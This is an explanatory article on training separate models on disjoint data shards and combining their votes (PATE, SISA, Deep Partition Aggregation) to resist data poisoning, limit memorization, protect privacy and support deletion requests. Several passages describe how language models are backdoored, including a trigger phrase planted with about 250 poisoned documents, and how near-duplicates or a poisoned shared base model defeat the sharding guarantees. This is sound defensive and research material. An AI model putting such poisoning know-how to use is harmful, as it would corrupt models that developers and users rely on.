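# Training on separate data shards and combining the models: a defense against poisoning, memorization and unwanted behavior

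## How splitting the data limits what one record can do

To train on separate data shards, developers split the training data into non-overlapping parts, called shards, and train one model independently on each. They then combine the models' outputs into one answer by a fixed rule, often a majority vote. Each record reaches only one model, so a single record can change the combined answer only slightly. Researchers have used this design to delete people's data on request, protect privacy, resist tampering with training data, limit the copying of protected text and outvote models that misbehave. Most of the early work was on classifiers, which choose one label from a short list, such as spam or not spam. The newer work is on language models.

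### Language models and their training data

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often has around 50,000. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A 100-token answer therefore takes 100 choices, each depending on the ones before it, whereas a classifier makes one choice per input.

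Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text that mostly comes from the public web. A model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set, such as instructions paired with good answers or a company's own documents. Preference training uses pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one, and makes responses like the better ones more likely. Updating all the weights of a large model is expensive, so many developers freeze the pretrained weights and fine-tune only an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. The usual kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

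Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that attackers can interfere at any of these stages. Data poisoning means adding or altering training records so that the trained model misbehaves. In a simple example from *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), an attacker targets a spam filter that learns from labeled mail by sending spam stuffed with words from ordinary business email. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts sending legitimate messages to the junk folder.

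A backdoor is misbehavior that training has tied to a particular trigger in the input. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted one by adding training documents in which a trigger phrase precedes gibberish. The resulting models wrote normally until the phrase appeared in a prompt, and then produced gibberish. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because few testers will happen to type the trigger.

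Memorization, a model's ability to reproduce particular training text, can occur without an attacker. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* illustrates it with the lawsuit The New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023. An exhibit showed GPT-4 continuing the opening sentences of Times articles with long stretches of the original wording. If the text is a medical record, the same ability can leak private information.

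Unwanted behavior is the broadest of these terms and covers any output the developers would want to prevent, whatever its cause. In one of Ghitu and Wicker's examples, a model answers a question about cleaning a kitchen counter by recommending a mix of bleach and ammonia, which gives off toxic gas. A poisoner might have planted that advice, or the model might have learned it from a carelessly written web page.

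### Assign, isolate, combine

Sharding doesn't depend on detecting poisoned records. Its proofs hold even if the training data already contain poison and nobody ever learns which records were bad. Much of the work on poisoning instead takes the more obvious approach of trying to find the bad records and remove them.

The design begins with an assignment rule. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, who prove limits on what poisoned records can do to a classifier, compute a hash of each record, meaning a number that depends on the record's content and nothing else. With $k$ shards, a record $t$ from the training set $T$ goes to the shard whose number is the remainder of $h(t)$ after division by $k$:

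$$P_i = \{\, t \in T : h(t) \equiv i \pmod{k} \,\}$$

The hash can be very crude. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.

Next, the developers train one model per shard, in isolation. Ordinary distributed training also spreads data over many machines, but those machines exchange gradients, the corrections to the weights that each batch of data produces, so every record ends up influencing every weight. SISA, the method introduced in *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019), allows no such exchange between shards. It deletes a record by retraining only the model whose shard held it, which requires that the record never influenced the other models.

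At run time, every shard model receives the same input, and an aggregation rule combines their outputs into one. The simplest rule is a majority vote. Bourtoule and colleagues also tried averaging the models' full probability lists, which keeps information about runner-up answers that a vote discards. For generated text, some methods take the lowest probability any model assigns to each token and rescale the results to add up to one, so a continuation that only one model has memorized gets little weight.

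The rule for combining the shard models' outputs must not learn from the training data. Bourtoule and colleagues considered adding a controller model that would learn which shard model to trust for each input. They dropped it because the accuracy gain was modest and a deletion request could require retraining the controller too.

### One record, one vote

Suppose there are 50 shards. On some input, 30 of the 50 models vote for answer A, 12 for B and 8 for C. The system outputs A, with a vote margin of 18.

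Now someone slips one extra record into the training data. It lands in one shard and can affect only the model trained on that shard, so the other 49 models are the same as they would have been without it. Nobody can say in advance how strongly the record will affect that one model, because no practical method traces a single record's effect through the training of a large neural network. The analysis therefore assumes the worst, which Ghitu and Wicker describe as one altered record that may switch its shard's vote to any answer. The worst case for A is that the affected model was one of the 30 that voted for A and now votes for B. The count becomes 29, 13 and 8, the margin falls from 18 to 16, and the output is still A.

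The proofs rest on that last point. With a single model trained on all the data, a defender would have to measure or bound each record's influence, which is hard. Isolation guarantees by construction that a record has zero influence on 49 of the 50 models, but it leaves the remaining model completely unprotected. An attacker's control over the vote is therefore limited by how many shards the poisoned records reach, so a thousand of them in one shard still control only one vote.

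Levine and Feizi count insertions and deletions, and treat an edit as one of each, because the edited version has a new hash and may belong to a different shard. A single edit can therefore affect two models and, at worst, change a vote of 30 to 12 into 28 to 14. Some papers report their main results in edits and others in insertions, and the difference can be a factor of two.

A wide margin means that a few records could not have changed the answer. The answer can still be wrong, because 30 models can all make the same ordinary mistake.

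Training on isolated shards lowers accuracy. With 50 equal shards, each model learns from 2% of the data, and Bourtoule and colleagues warn that the results may be weak learners, meaning models clearly worse than one trained on the full set. They expect the gap to widen on complex tasks with few examples per class, and voting to recover only some of it. Total training compute need not grow much, because 50 short runs process about as many records as one long run. Inference takes more compute because every query goes through all 50 models, and with language models this happens for every token.

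Training on parts of the data and voting predates all of these uses. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, drew 50 random samples from a training set, grew a decision tree on each and let the trees vote, which cut classification errors by between 6% and 77% across datasets. His goal was accuracy, so he had no reason to keep records apart. Each sample was as large as the original set, drawn with replacement, and left out about 37% of the records, so a typical record influenced about 32 of the 50 trees. The use of this idea for privacy began with the subsample-and-aggregate method, which Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith introduced in 2007 and set out in full in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (2011). The method computes a statistic separately on $m$ small random samples of a database, combines the $m$ results with a function that a few outliers cannot change much,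 and adds random noise before releasing the answer. The samples may overlap, but with high probability no person's record appears in more than $\sqrt{m}$ of them. With disjoint shards, each record appears in only one. PATE (a 2016 scheme for private learning by noisy vote), SISA and Deep Partition Aggregation all use disjoint shards.

### What the guarantees take for granted

Splitting the data guarantees that each record can affect at most one model's vote. Whether this protects anyone depends on conditions that splitting can't enforce, and methods that build on this guarantee depend on the same conditions.

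The defense works only if the harmful or private item appears in few shards, and how few depends on the aggregation rule. A majority vote needs most of the models to have trained without the item, while a rule that takes the lowest probability any model assigns needs only one. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) assumes only that, for every sensitive example, at least one model trained on neither that example nor anything equivalent to it in meaning.

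Even the weaker condition can fail against a realistic attacker. Souly and colleagues needed just 250 documents to plant their backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data the models also trained on. If 250 documents are scattered at random over 50 shards, almost certainly no more than one or two shards will receive none, so counting the touched shards gives no useful guarantee. Each model would train on only about five of the documents, and since 100 were too few to plant the backdoor in these experiments, five might well do nothing. That is a reasonable hope, but it depends on how models learn, so a proof that only counts votes can't establish it.

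Duplicates are a common form of the same problem. Exact copies of a whole record are harmless when a hash of the content determines the shard, because they all go to the same one. A copy with one changed character has a different hash and can go to any shard. Twenty slightly different copies of a news story would reach about 17 of the 50 shards on average.

Standard cleaning often misses such copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, planted 100-token sequences in books, ten times each, and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books. They then tested how well an attacker could tell planted sequences from new ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.90 when the ten copies were identical and 0.87 when each variant had four tokens replaced. It still scored 0.68 with 32 tokens replaced, compared with 0.59 for a sequence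 planted once. Yet four well-spaced replacements are enough to evade a filter that removes exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, a common setting. In The Pile, a widely used training set, almost 30% of the duplicated sequences they examined had at least one near-copy within four replaced tokens.

Some pipelines also remove duplicates only within parts of the data. The recipe in *GneissWeb* (2025), a large pretraining dataset, cuts the data into pieces to make the job manageable and removes repeated passages within each piece separately, so copies in different pieces can survive. That is tolerable for ordinary training, but if each piece became a shard, the surviving copies would break the isolation between shards.

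Segal and colleagues suggest putting similar examples into the same shard, and list near-duplicates as an open problem. With grouping, one model could memorize a near-duplicated text thoroughly, but the others would never train on it, as the guarantee requires. However, grouping is hard to reconcile with the condition that the rule assigning records to shards must not itself let one record influence the rest.

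If a developer sorts the records and cuts the list into 50 equal shards, adding one record at the top pushes others across every boundary and changes all 50 shards. Levine and Feizi therefore require that a record's shard depend on that record alone. They also sort the records within each shard and fix the random seed, so that the order in which data arrive can't change a model. Grouping by similarity usually means comparing records with each other, so one well-chosen addition could move many others to different shards. Assigning records by a hash of the author's name or the source website would avoid this, but it would reliably keep copies together only if they share an author or a site.

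Finally, anything that all the models share must be uncontaminated. They can safely share data that the attacker can't change. In one variant of their method, Levine and Feizi train every model on all the images without labels and split only the labels, so they claim protection only against changed labels.

For language models, the shared part is usually the pretrained base. Pretraining 50 large models from scratch is rarely affordable, so developers take one base model and fine-tune it, or an adapter on top of it, once per shard. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks on pretraining data whose effects persist after clean fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean data, their language-switching backdoor weakened slowly. If the base model has a backdoor that fine-tuning doesn't remove, all 50 shard models inherit it, and on a prompt with the trigger they may vote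 50 to 0 for the attacker's answer. A certificate computed from this maximum margin would be correct, but it would cover only changes to the fine-tuning data.

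## 2016 to 2018: noisy votes that protect private records

A majority vote among shard models limits what one record can change, but the result can still reveal something about that record. *Privacy and machine learning* (Papernot and Goodfellow, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that trains two models on different patients, with Jane Smith's file in only one model's shard. If the models disagree about a patient very like Jane, publishing both answers gives away private information about her. A close vote among 50 models has the same problem, because one record can decide the published answer. Someone who already knew the other records could then work backward from the answer to the missing one.

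PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) hides the effect of a single record by adding random noise to the vote counts. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*.

### From private records to a public student

In PATE, developers first train one model, called a teacher, on each shard of the private data. They can use any learning algorithm, including one with no privacy protections. The teachers may therefore memorize their records, so their weights have to stay secret.

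Next, the developers collect public inputs that have no labels, such as images of digits that nobody has classified. Each teacher votes for one class on each input. If $n_j(x)$ is the number of votes for class $j$ on input $x$, the system draws a separate random number $Z_j$ for every class, adds it to the count and releases only the name of the winner:

$$f(x) = \arg\max_j \{\, n_j(x) + Z_j \,\}$$

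This is called the noisy-max rule. In 2016 the noise came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than the bell curve. Its scale was $1/\gamma$, so a smaller $\gamma$ meant more noise and more privacy.

Finally, the developers train a new model, the student, on the public inputs and the released labels. They deploy the student and can then discard the teachers and the private data.

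The developers could skip the student and let users query the noisy ensemble directly. This is called private prediction. It protects the answers but not the weights, and each answer reveals a little more about the private records, so the operator would eventually have to stop or collect new data and train new teachers. With a student, the number of labels it trained on fixes the total privacy loss. Its later answers depend only on those labels and on public inputs, and further computation on information that is already private cannot make it less private. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, calls this basic property of differential privacy invariance to post-processing. Users can therefore query the student without limit, and an attacker who inspects its weights could at worst recover the released labels. The privacy guarantee carries over automatically through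 distillation (training one model on the outputs of others), though a sharded ensemble's other guarantees may not.

Hamm, Cao and Belkin (2016) had already trained a reusable classifier on an ensemble's labels in *Learning Privately from Multiparty Data*. Their privacy guarantee held only for simple student models, in effect logistic regression. PATE removed that restriction, so the student could be a deep network.

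### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy puts a number on how much an output can depend on one record. Take two datasets that differ in a single record, and a randomized procedure that turns a dataset into an output. For any set of possible outputs, let $p$ be the probability that the procedure's output falls in the set when it runs on the first dataset, and $p'$ the probability when it runs on the second. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every set of outputs,

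$$p \le e^{\varepsilon} p' + \delta$$

If $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, Jane's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. At $\varepsilon = 2$ the factor is about 7, and at $\varepsilon = 8$ it is almost 3,000, which is a weak formal guarantee. The second parameter, $\delta$, is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails. In *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems*, Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017) warn that such a failure could plainly reveal one or a few training records. Researchers therefore choose a $\delta$ smaller than one divided by the number of records.

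Differential privacy limits what an output reveals about any single record, but it doesn't keep the vote counts secret. Anyone who can submit the same input to a noisy ensemble many times can estimate the counts from how often each answer comes back. Wang, Schuster and colleagues (*In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, 2022) show that this leakage becomes easier to exploit as the noise grows. The leakage doesn't break the formal guarantee, but they argue that it clearly violates what people expect of a private system.

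### The cost of one answer

Take the 50 models from the earlier example, which voted 30 for A, 12 for B and 8 for C, and add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each count. B overtakes A only if the difference between their two noise draws exceeds the margin of 18. That difference has a standard deviation of $5\sqrt{2}$, or about 7.1, so the probability is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{30-12}{2 \cdot 5}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erfc}(1.8) \approx 0.0055$$

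where erfc is the complementary error function, a standard way of writing the tail of a bell curve. The runner-up wins in roughly 0.5% of draws.

If changing one record switches a vote from A to B, the counts become 29, 13 and 8. B then overtakes A in about 1.2% of draws, and A's chance of winning falls from about 99.4% to 98.7%. An observer who sees the label A can hardly tell which of the two datasets produced it.

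A guarantee must hold for every possible vote, including close ones, so the basic calculation ignores the margin and uses only the shift in the counts. Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), who refined PATE in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, measure the distance between two output distributions $P$ and $Q$ by their Rényi divergence:

$$D_\lambda(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{\ln \sum_y P(y)^{\lambda}\, Q(y)^{1-\lambda}}{\lambda - 1}$$

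The sum runs over every possible output $y$. The order $\lambda$, a number above 1, controls how much weight goes to the outputs whose probabilities differ most. When one count changes by one, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ limits the divergence to $\lambda/(2\sigma^2)$. Switching a vote lowers one count and raises another, so the bound for each answer doubles to $\lambda/\sigma^2$, which is $\lambda/25$ in the example.

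These costs add up from one answer to the next. After $k$ answers, the ordinary privacy parameter is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{k\lambda}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda - 1}$$

for whichever $\lambda$ gives the smallest result. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, one answer costs an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.4, and a hundred cost about 17.6.

This calculation assumes only one thing about the private data, that one record changes at most one vote. It therefore protects all of a person's records together if the developer puts them in the same shard, but the protection weakens if they are spread over many shards.

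### Why agreement is cheap

An $\varepsilon$ of 17.6 for 100 labels would be nearly worthless as a privacy guarantee. With Laplace noise of scale 20, the worst-case calculation in the 2016 paper gives an $\varepsilon$ of 5.8 for 100 labels and about 26 for 1,000. A finer analysis that takes the actual votes into account made PATE practical.

When nearly all teachers agree, the noisy vote almost certainly produces the same winner with or without any particular record, so releasing that winner reveals very little about the record. The proof takes an upper bound $\tilde{q}$ on the probability that noise changes the winner, then bounds the privacy loss by a function that approaches zero as $\tilde{q}$ does. In the example, $\tilde{q}$ is about 0.64% (0.55% for B overtaking A and 0.09% for C). A hundred answers with this margin give a total $\varepsilon$ of about 7.7, down from 17.6.

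A close vote reduces the privacy loss little or not at all. If 25 teachers vote for each of two answers, switching one vote changes each answer's chance of being chosen by about 11 percentage points, compared with less than one point in the earlier example. Close votes are also more often wrong. The teachers learned from different records, so broad agreement among them suggests a general pattern in the data. The labels with the highest privacy loss therefore tend to be the least useful for training the student.

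The finer $\varepsilon$ depends on votes that depend on private data, so publishing its exact value can leak information. The 2016 paper still reports the exact values. For the 2018 version, Papernot and colleagues worked out how to add noise to the published figure, using the smooth-sensitivity method of Nissim and colleagues. On one task, this raised the expected $\varepsilon$ from 2.00 to 2.52.

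### The refinements of 2018

The first change in 2018 replaced Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, in a rule called GNMax. Laplace noise occasionally takes very large values, which matters most when there are many classes. Suppose the running example had 147 more classes, none with any votes. One of these empty classes could win in up to 8% of draws with Laplace noise, but in less than 0.2% with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation.

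The second change lets the ensemble decline to answer. The confident aggregator (Confident-GNMax) works in two steps:

1. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_1$ to the highest vote count and compares the result with a threshold $T$.
2. If the noisy count reaches $T$, it runs GNMax on the votes with a smaller standard deviation $\sigma_2$ and releases the winner. Otherwise it returns no label, and the student discards that input.

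The check needs noise because even a refusal reveals something about the votes. Each check also loses some privacy, whether or not the input is answered, so the developers make $\sigma_1$ large to keep that loss small. For handwritten digits, with 250 teachers, the settings were $T = 200$, $\sigma_1 = 150$ and $\sigma_2 = 40$. With this much noise, a unanimous vote fails the check about 37% of the time, and an input on which only half the teachers agree passes about 31% of the time. Inputs with more agreement are still more likely to pass, and the student can do without some good labels because public inputs are plentiful.

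A third rule, the interactive aggregator, compares the teachers' votes with the student's current predictions. The larger privacy loss from answering occurs mainly on inputs where the teachers agree with each other but the student doesn't yet agree with them. Where the student is already confident, the rule reinforces the student's prediction.

### What the experiments measured

The 2016 experiments used 250 teachers on each of four tasks. For MNIST, the models identified handwritten digits, and for SVHN, digits in photographs of house numbers. For Adult, they used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For Diabetes, they predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The 2018 experiments added Glyph, a task with 150 printed symbols and 65 million training images, and used 5,000 teachers for it.

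| Task | Noise and rule | Labels released | $\varepsilon$ | $\delta$ | Student accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Laplace (2016) | 100 | 2.04 | $10^{-5}$ | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Confident (2018) | 286 | 1.97 | $10^{-5}$ | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | Laplace (2016) | 1,000 | 8.19 | $10^{-6}$ | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Confident (2018) | 3,098 | 4.96 | $10^{-6}$ | 91.6% | 92.8% |
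| Adult | Laplace (2016) | 500 | 2.66 | $10^{-5}$ | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Adult | Confident (2018) | 524 | 1.90 | $10^{-5}$ | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Diabetes | Laplace (2016) | 500 | 1.44 | $10^{-5}$ | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Glyph | Laplace (2018) | 4,000 | 4.3 | $10^{-8}$ | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Confident (2018) | 10,762 | 2.03 | $10^{-8}$ | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Interactive (2018) | 4,341 | 0.837 | $10^{-8}$ | 73.2% | 82.2% |

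(For the interactive run, the 2018 paper's text gives 10,422 answered queries, not the 4,341 in its results table.)

On MNIST, each teacher trained on about 200 images and was right 84% of the time on average. The noisy vote of all 250 teachers was right 93% of the time, and the student was right 98% of the time. The student can be more accurate than its labels because it also learns from unlabeled images. The teachers labeled only 100 of its 9,000 public images. Papernot and colleagues caution that this may work less well on data such as medical records, where the categories don't correspond to obvious visual differences.

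They also tested having the teachers release a probability for every class instead of only the winning class. Students trained on these probabilities were slightly more accurate, but not by enough to justify the extra privacy loss.

On MNIST, SVHN and Adult, the confident aggregator released more labels at a lower $\varepsilon$, and the students became more accurate. Filtering itself improved accuracy, since with the same number of labels, students trained on the filtered, noisy labels almost always did better than students trained on labels released without privacy protection. On Glyph, students were still about seven percentage points less accurate than a model trained in the ordinary way. At least 10% of the Glyph images have wrong labels and some symbols are much rarer than others, so the teachers often disagree about the inputs from which the student has most to learn.

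These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. The "public" inputs were held-out images or records from the same source as the private ones, so they matched the private data better than most real public data would. The 2016 MNIST student was tested on only 1,000 images, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points is a single image. In 2018 the researchers tuned some of the noise settings with full access to the private data, which a real deployment couldn't do without using more of its privacy budget.

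### Public data, thin shards and fixed classes

PATE needs unlabeled inputs that are public and similar to the private data. Digits and ordinary photographs are easy to find, but a hospital's records of a rare disease may have no public equivalent. *TabPATE* (2026), a method for tables of data, has the teachers label synthetic inputs instead. It can use part of the privacy budget to compute noisy totals of the private columns, then generate artificial rows that match the resulting averages and spreads. The confident aggregator then labels those rows. Averages and spreads can describe a table's columns reasonably well, but they wouldn't be enough to generate realistic photographs or documents.

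Adding shards allows stronger privacy but can make each teacher less accurate. If 250 teachers split in the same proportions as the 50 in the example, the margin grows from 18 to 90 votes. The noise can then be five times larger without changing the winner any more often, and the worst-case $\varepsilon$ for a hundred answers drops from 17.6 to about 2.9. But each teacher trains on a fifth as much data. Beyond some point, the teachers become too inaccurate to agree, and the larger ensemble loses its advantage. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a later variant that uses nearest neighbors to avoid splitting the data.

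The main alternative to PATE is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which trains one model on all the data, caps the size of each record's gradient and adds noise at every step. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, McMahan and colleagues used it to reach 97% accuracy on MNIST at an $\varepsilon$ of 8. PATE soon beat that result with the help of public images. In *Personalized DP-SGD using Sampling Mechanisms* (2023), a DP-SGD variant that could use the same public data roughly matched a PATE variant on MNIST and scored 74% to 75% on the harder SVHN, compared with 63% to 66% for PATE.

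PATE did have an advantage over noisy-gradient training (DP-SGD) on unbalanced data. In *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021), both methods reduced accuracy most for under-represented groups in MNIST and SVHN, but PATE reduced it much less. DP-SGD has still become the usual choice, and is now used for language models such as *VaultGemma* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model trained entirely with differential privacy.

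In 2018, PATE also required a fixed list of classes, because the rule has to count votes for each one. As the list grows, the votes spread out and the ensemble needs more teachers. The Glyph experiment already used 5,000 teachers for 150 classes. For a language model, the list would be its whole vocabulary, and teachers could disagree without any of them being wrong, because several tokens may continue a sentence equally well. Each token would also need its own vote, which would add to the privacy loss. Researchers began adapting the method to generated text only in 2022.

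## 2019 to 2023: retraining one shard to delete a record

PATE's noise keeps the influence of any one record small but never removes it entirely. People who ask a company to erase their data want it removed entirely, and both the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give them a right to request erasure. Deleting a record from a database is easy, but a model that trained on the record may still have memorized it. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that differential privacy could guarantee complete removal only at $\varepsilon = 0$, where a model would learn nothing from its data.

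The reliable way to remove a record's influence from a model is to retrain from scratch without that record. For a large model, this takes too much computation to repeat for every request. SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training) splits the data in advance so that deleting a record requires repeating only a small part of the training.

### What counts as unlearning

Training is partly random. The initial weights and the order of the data differ between runs, so two runs on the same records produce two different models. A deletion procedure therefore can't aim to reproduce one particular model, and Bourtoule and colleagues define success in terms of probabilities. Let $A(D)$ be the random model that training on dataset $D$ produces, and let $U$ be the procedure that deletes a record $d$ from a trained model. $U$ achieves unlearning if, for every set $E$ of possible models,

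$$\Pr[\,U(A(D \cup \{d\}),\, d) \in E\,] = \Pr[\,A(D) \in E\,]$$

Unlearning is exact if training on a record and then deleting it gives each possible model the same probability as training without the record (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, 2022). Approximate methods usually adjust the existing model's weights and only come close to that distribution. According to *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2023), the only known exact methods for deep neural networks involve retraining. SISA also retrains, but on much less data than retraining from scratch would require.

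The definition describes a procedure, so nobody can tell from a finished model whether the procedure was followed. The same weights could have come from training with or without the record. Bourtoule and colleagues assume the provider is honest, and suggest that it could publish its code or let a regulator audit it.

### From request to retrained model

Suppose a provider has a million records and splits them into 20 shards of 50,000. It then divides each shard into 50 slices of 1,000 records and trains each shard model in stages:

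1. It trains a new model on the first slice alone and saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that point.
2. It continues training the same model on the first two slices together and saves another checkpoint.
3. It keeps adding one slice at a time until the model has trained on all 50.

The 20 finished models answer queries by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities.

Jane Smith asks the provider to delete her record, which is in slice 30 of shard 7. The provider removes the record, loads the checkpoint saved after slice 29 and retrains from there. It must also replace the later checkpoints for shard 7, because her record influenced them. The other 19 models stay as they are because they never trained on her record.

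Slicing uses extra storage, here for 1,000 checkpoints. Bourtoule and colleagues considered the storage worthwhile because a gigabyte in the cloud then cost 2 to 6 cents a month, while a graphics processor cost at least 25 cents an hour. In their tests, slicing didn't reduce accuracy as long as they adjusted the number of passes through the data to keep total training time the same. Slicing helps only if training can continue from a saved state, as gradient descent can. A decision tree has to be retrained from scratch whenever its data change, so it benefits only from sharding.

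### What a deletion costs

Bourtoule and colleagues measure cost by the number of records the provider has to train on again, after checking that training time grows in proportion to it. With $N$ records and $S$ shards, one request costs about $N/S$. If the provider handles $K$ requests one at a time, the expected total is

$$\left(\frac{N}{S} + \frac{1}{2S} - 1\right)K - \frac{K^2}{2S}$$

When $K$ is small compared with $N$, this is close to $KN/S$. The other terms account for the shards shrinking as records leave.

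The provider can also collect requests and process them as a batch. A shard escapes retraining only if all $K$ requests fall elsewhere, which has probability $(1 - 1/S)^K$. The expected number of records retrained is therefore

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^K\right) - K$$

For 20 shards and a large dataset, the formula gives:

| Requests in the batch | Share of the data retrained | Speed-up over full retraining |
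|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 times |
| 8 | 34% | 3.0 times |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 40 | 87% | 1.1 times |
| 60 | 95% | 1.05 times |

This explains the paper's rule that the gains disappear beyond about $3S$ requests. At an average of three requests per shard, the chance that a given shard receives none is about $e^{-3}$, or 5%, regardless of the number of shards.

How much computation SISA saves therefore depends on how long the provider can wait. If the provider must act on every request immediately, SISA takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain everything each time. If the provider can wait until it has 60 requests, it might as well train one model on all the data and retrain that.

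Bourtoule and colleagues argue that real requests are rare enough for SISA to help. They cite Google's experience with the right to be forgotten, where there was about one request per million records. But the savings depend on the number of requests per shard, and at that rate a dataset of a billion records would still receive 1,000 requests. A provider that handled those in one batch would need more than 333 shards to benefit at all.

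Slicing saves less than its best case suggests. If the deleted record is in the last of $R$ slices, the provider repeats only the last stage, and the shard retrains $(R+1)/2$ times faster. With 50 slices, that is 25.5 times. But the record is equally likely to be in any slice. If training a shard of $D$ records without slicing takes $e'$ passes through the data, the expected cost of one deletion is

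$$e'D\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}\right)$$

Slicing speeds up retraining by at most 1.5 times on average, however many slices there are. The late stages take the longest because they train on the most data, and almost every deletion requires repeating them. With 20 shards and 50 slices, the whole method speeds up a single deletion request by at most 510 times, and by about 30 times on average. When requests are handled in a batch, each affected shard must restart from the earliest slice that lost a record, which further reduces the benefit of slicing.

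A provider can reduce retraining further if it knows which users are likely to request deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company with users in three countries, where people in the smallest group were ten times as likely to make a request as people in the largest. Sorting records by that likelihood reduced the expected retraining by concentrating the expected deletions in a few small shards, but accuracy on the house-number photographs of SVHN fell from 95.7% to 94.4%.

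The standard layout spreads each class evenly across the slices, which makes it harder to delete a whole class. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proposes putting each class in its own slice, so that a lookup table can identify which slice to remove.

### Accuracy on easy and hard images

In the main speed tests, Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards with 50 slices each and deleted about 0.003% of each dataset. SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining after 8 deletions from Purchase, a two-class set of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster after 18 deletions from SVHN. By the batch formula, sharding alone would give speed-ups of about 3.0 and 1.7, so slicing contributed the rest. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both tasks.

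With more than 20 shards, accuracy fell by more than five points even on simple tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. Enough deletions also reduce accuracy, because they leave each shard with less data.

ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, was much harder. One model trained on all the data ranked the correct category among its top five answers 92.87% of the time, a measure called top-5 accuracy. SISA lost 16.14 points on average when the shard models voted for labels, and 11.77 when the researchers averaged the models' full probability lists. With 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA processed 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster than full retraining, and its top-5 accuracy was 19.45 points lower.

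The likely cause is that each shard contains few examples of each category. ImageNet has about 1,280 photographs per category, so with 20 shards each model trains on about 64 per category. Losses were larger when the researchers put fewer examples of each category in a shard.

Starting from a pretrained base model recovers most of the lost accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned copies of it on ten shards of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. Top-1 accuracy was about four points lower than with fine-tuning on all the data at once, and top-5 accuracy was less than one point lower. This approach works only if nobody can demand that records be deleted from the base model's training data, an assumption that later versions for language models also make.

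### When people ask because of what the model reveals

Gupta, Jung and colleagues pointed out in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) that SISA's guarantee depends on an unstated assumption, that people choose which records to delete without regard to the models the provider has published. But people may request deletion because of a published model. If security researchers show that a model exposes a particular group of people, for example, many of them will probably ask for their records to be deleted.

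The problem comes from the random assignment of records to shards, which SISA makes once and keeps, whereas full retraining would make a new one. If deletion requests depend on the published models, they can also depend on the old assignment. When they do, the remaining records will be split across the shards in a way that a new assignment would hardly ever produce.

Gupta and colleagues prove this with an artificial example. It has 300 different records, with two copies of each scattered at random over three shards. Each shard model is a lookup table that returns the correct label for any record in its shard and "don't know" for any other. The majority vote is right about a record only if its copies are in different shards, which happens for about 200 of the 300. If people then delete exactly those 200, the copies of every remaining record share a shard, so each record gets one correct vote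 out of three and the ensemble is wrong about all 100. Full retraining would scatter the copies again, and the new ensemble would be right about roughly 67 of the 100.

They also attacked neural networks on three image datasets, with either two or six shards, when the provider published the individual shard models. Networks tend to be overconfident about the images they trained on, so they guessed that each training image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident in the correct label. They then deleted the images they had assigned to half of the shards and checked whether those shards' models were less accurate than the others. With full retraining, either half would be equally likely to be less accurate, but with SISA, the targeted half was less accurate often enough to rule out exact unlearning.

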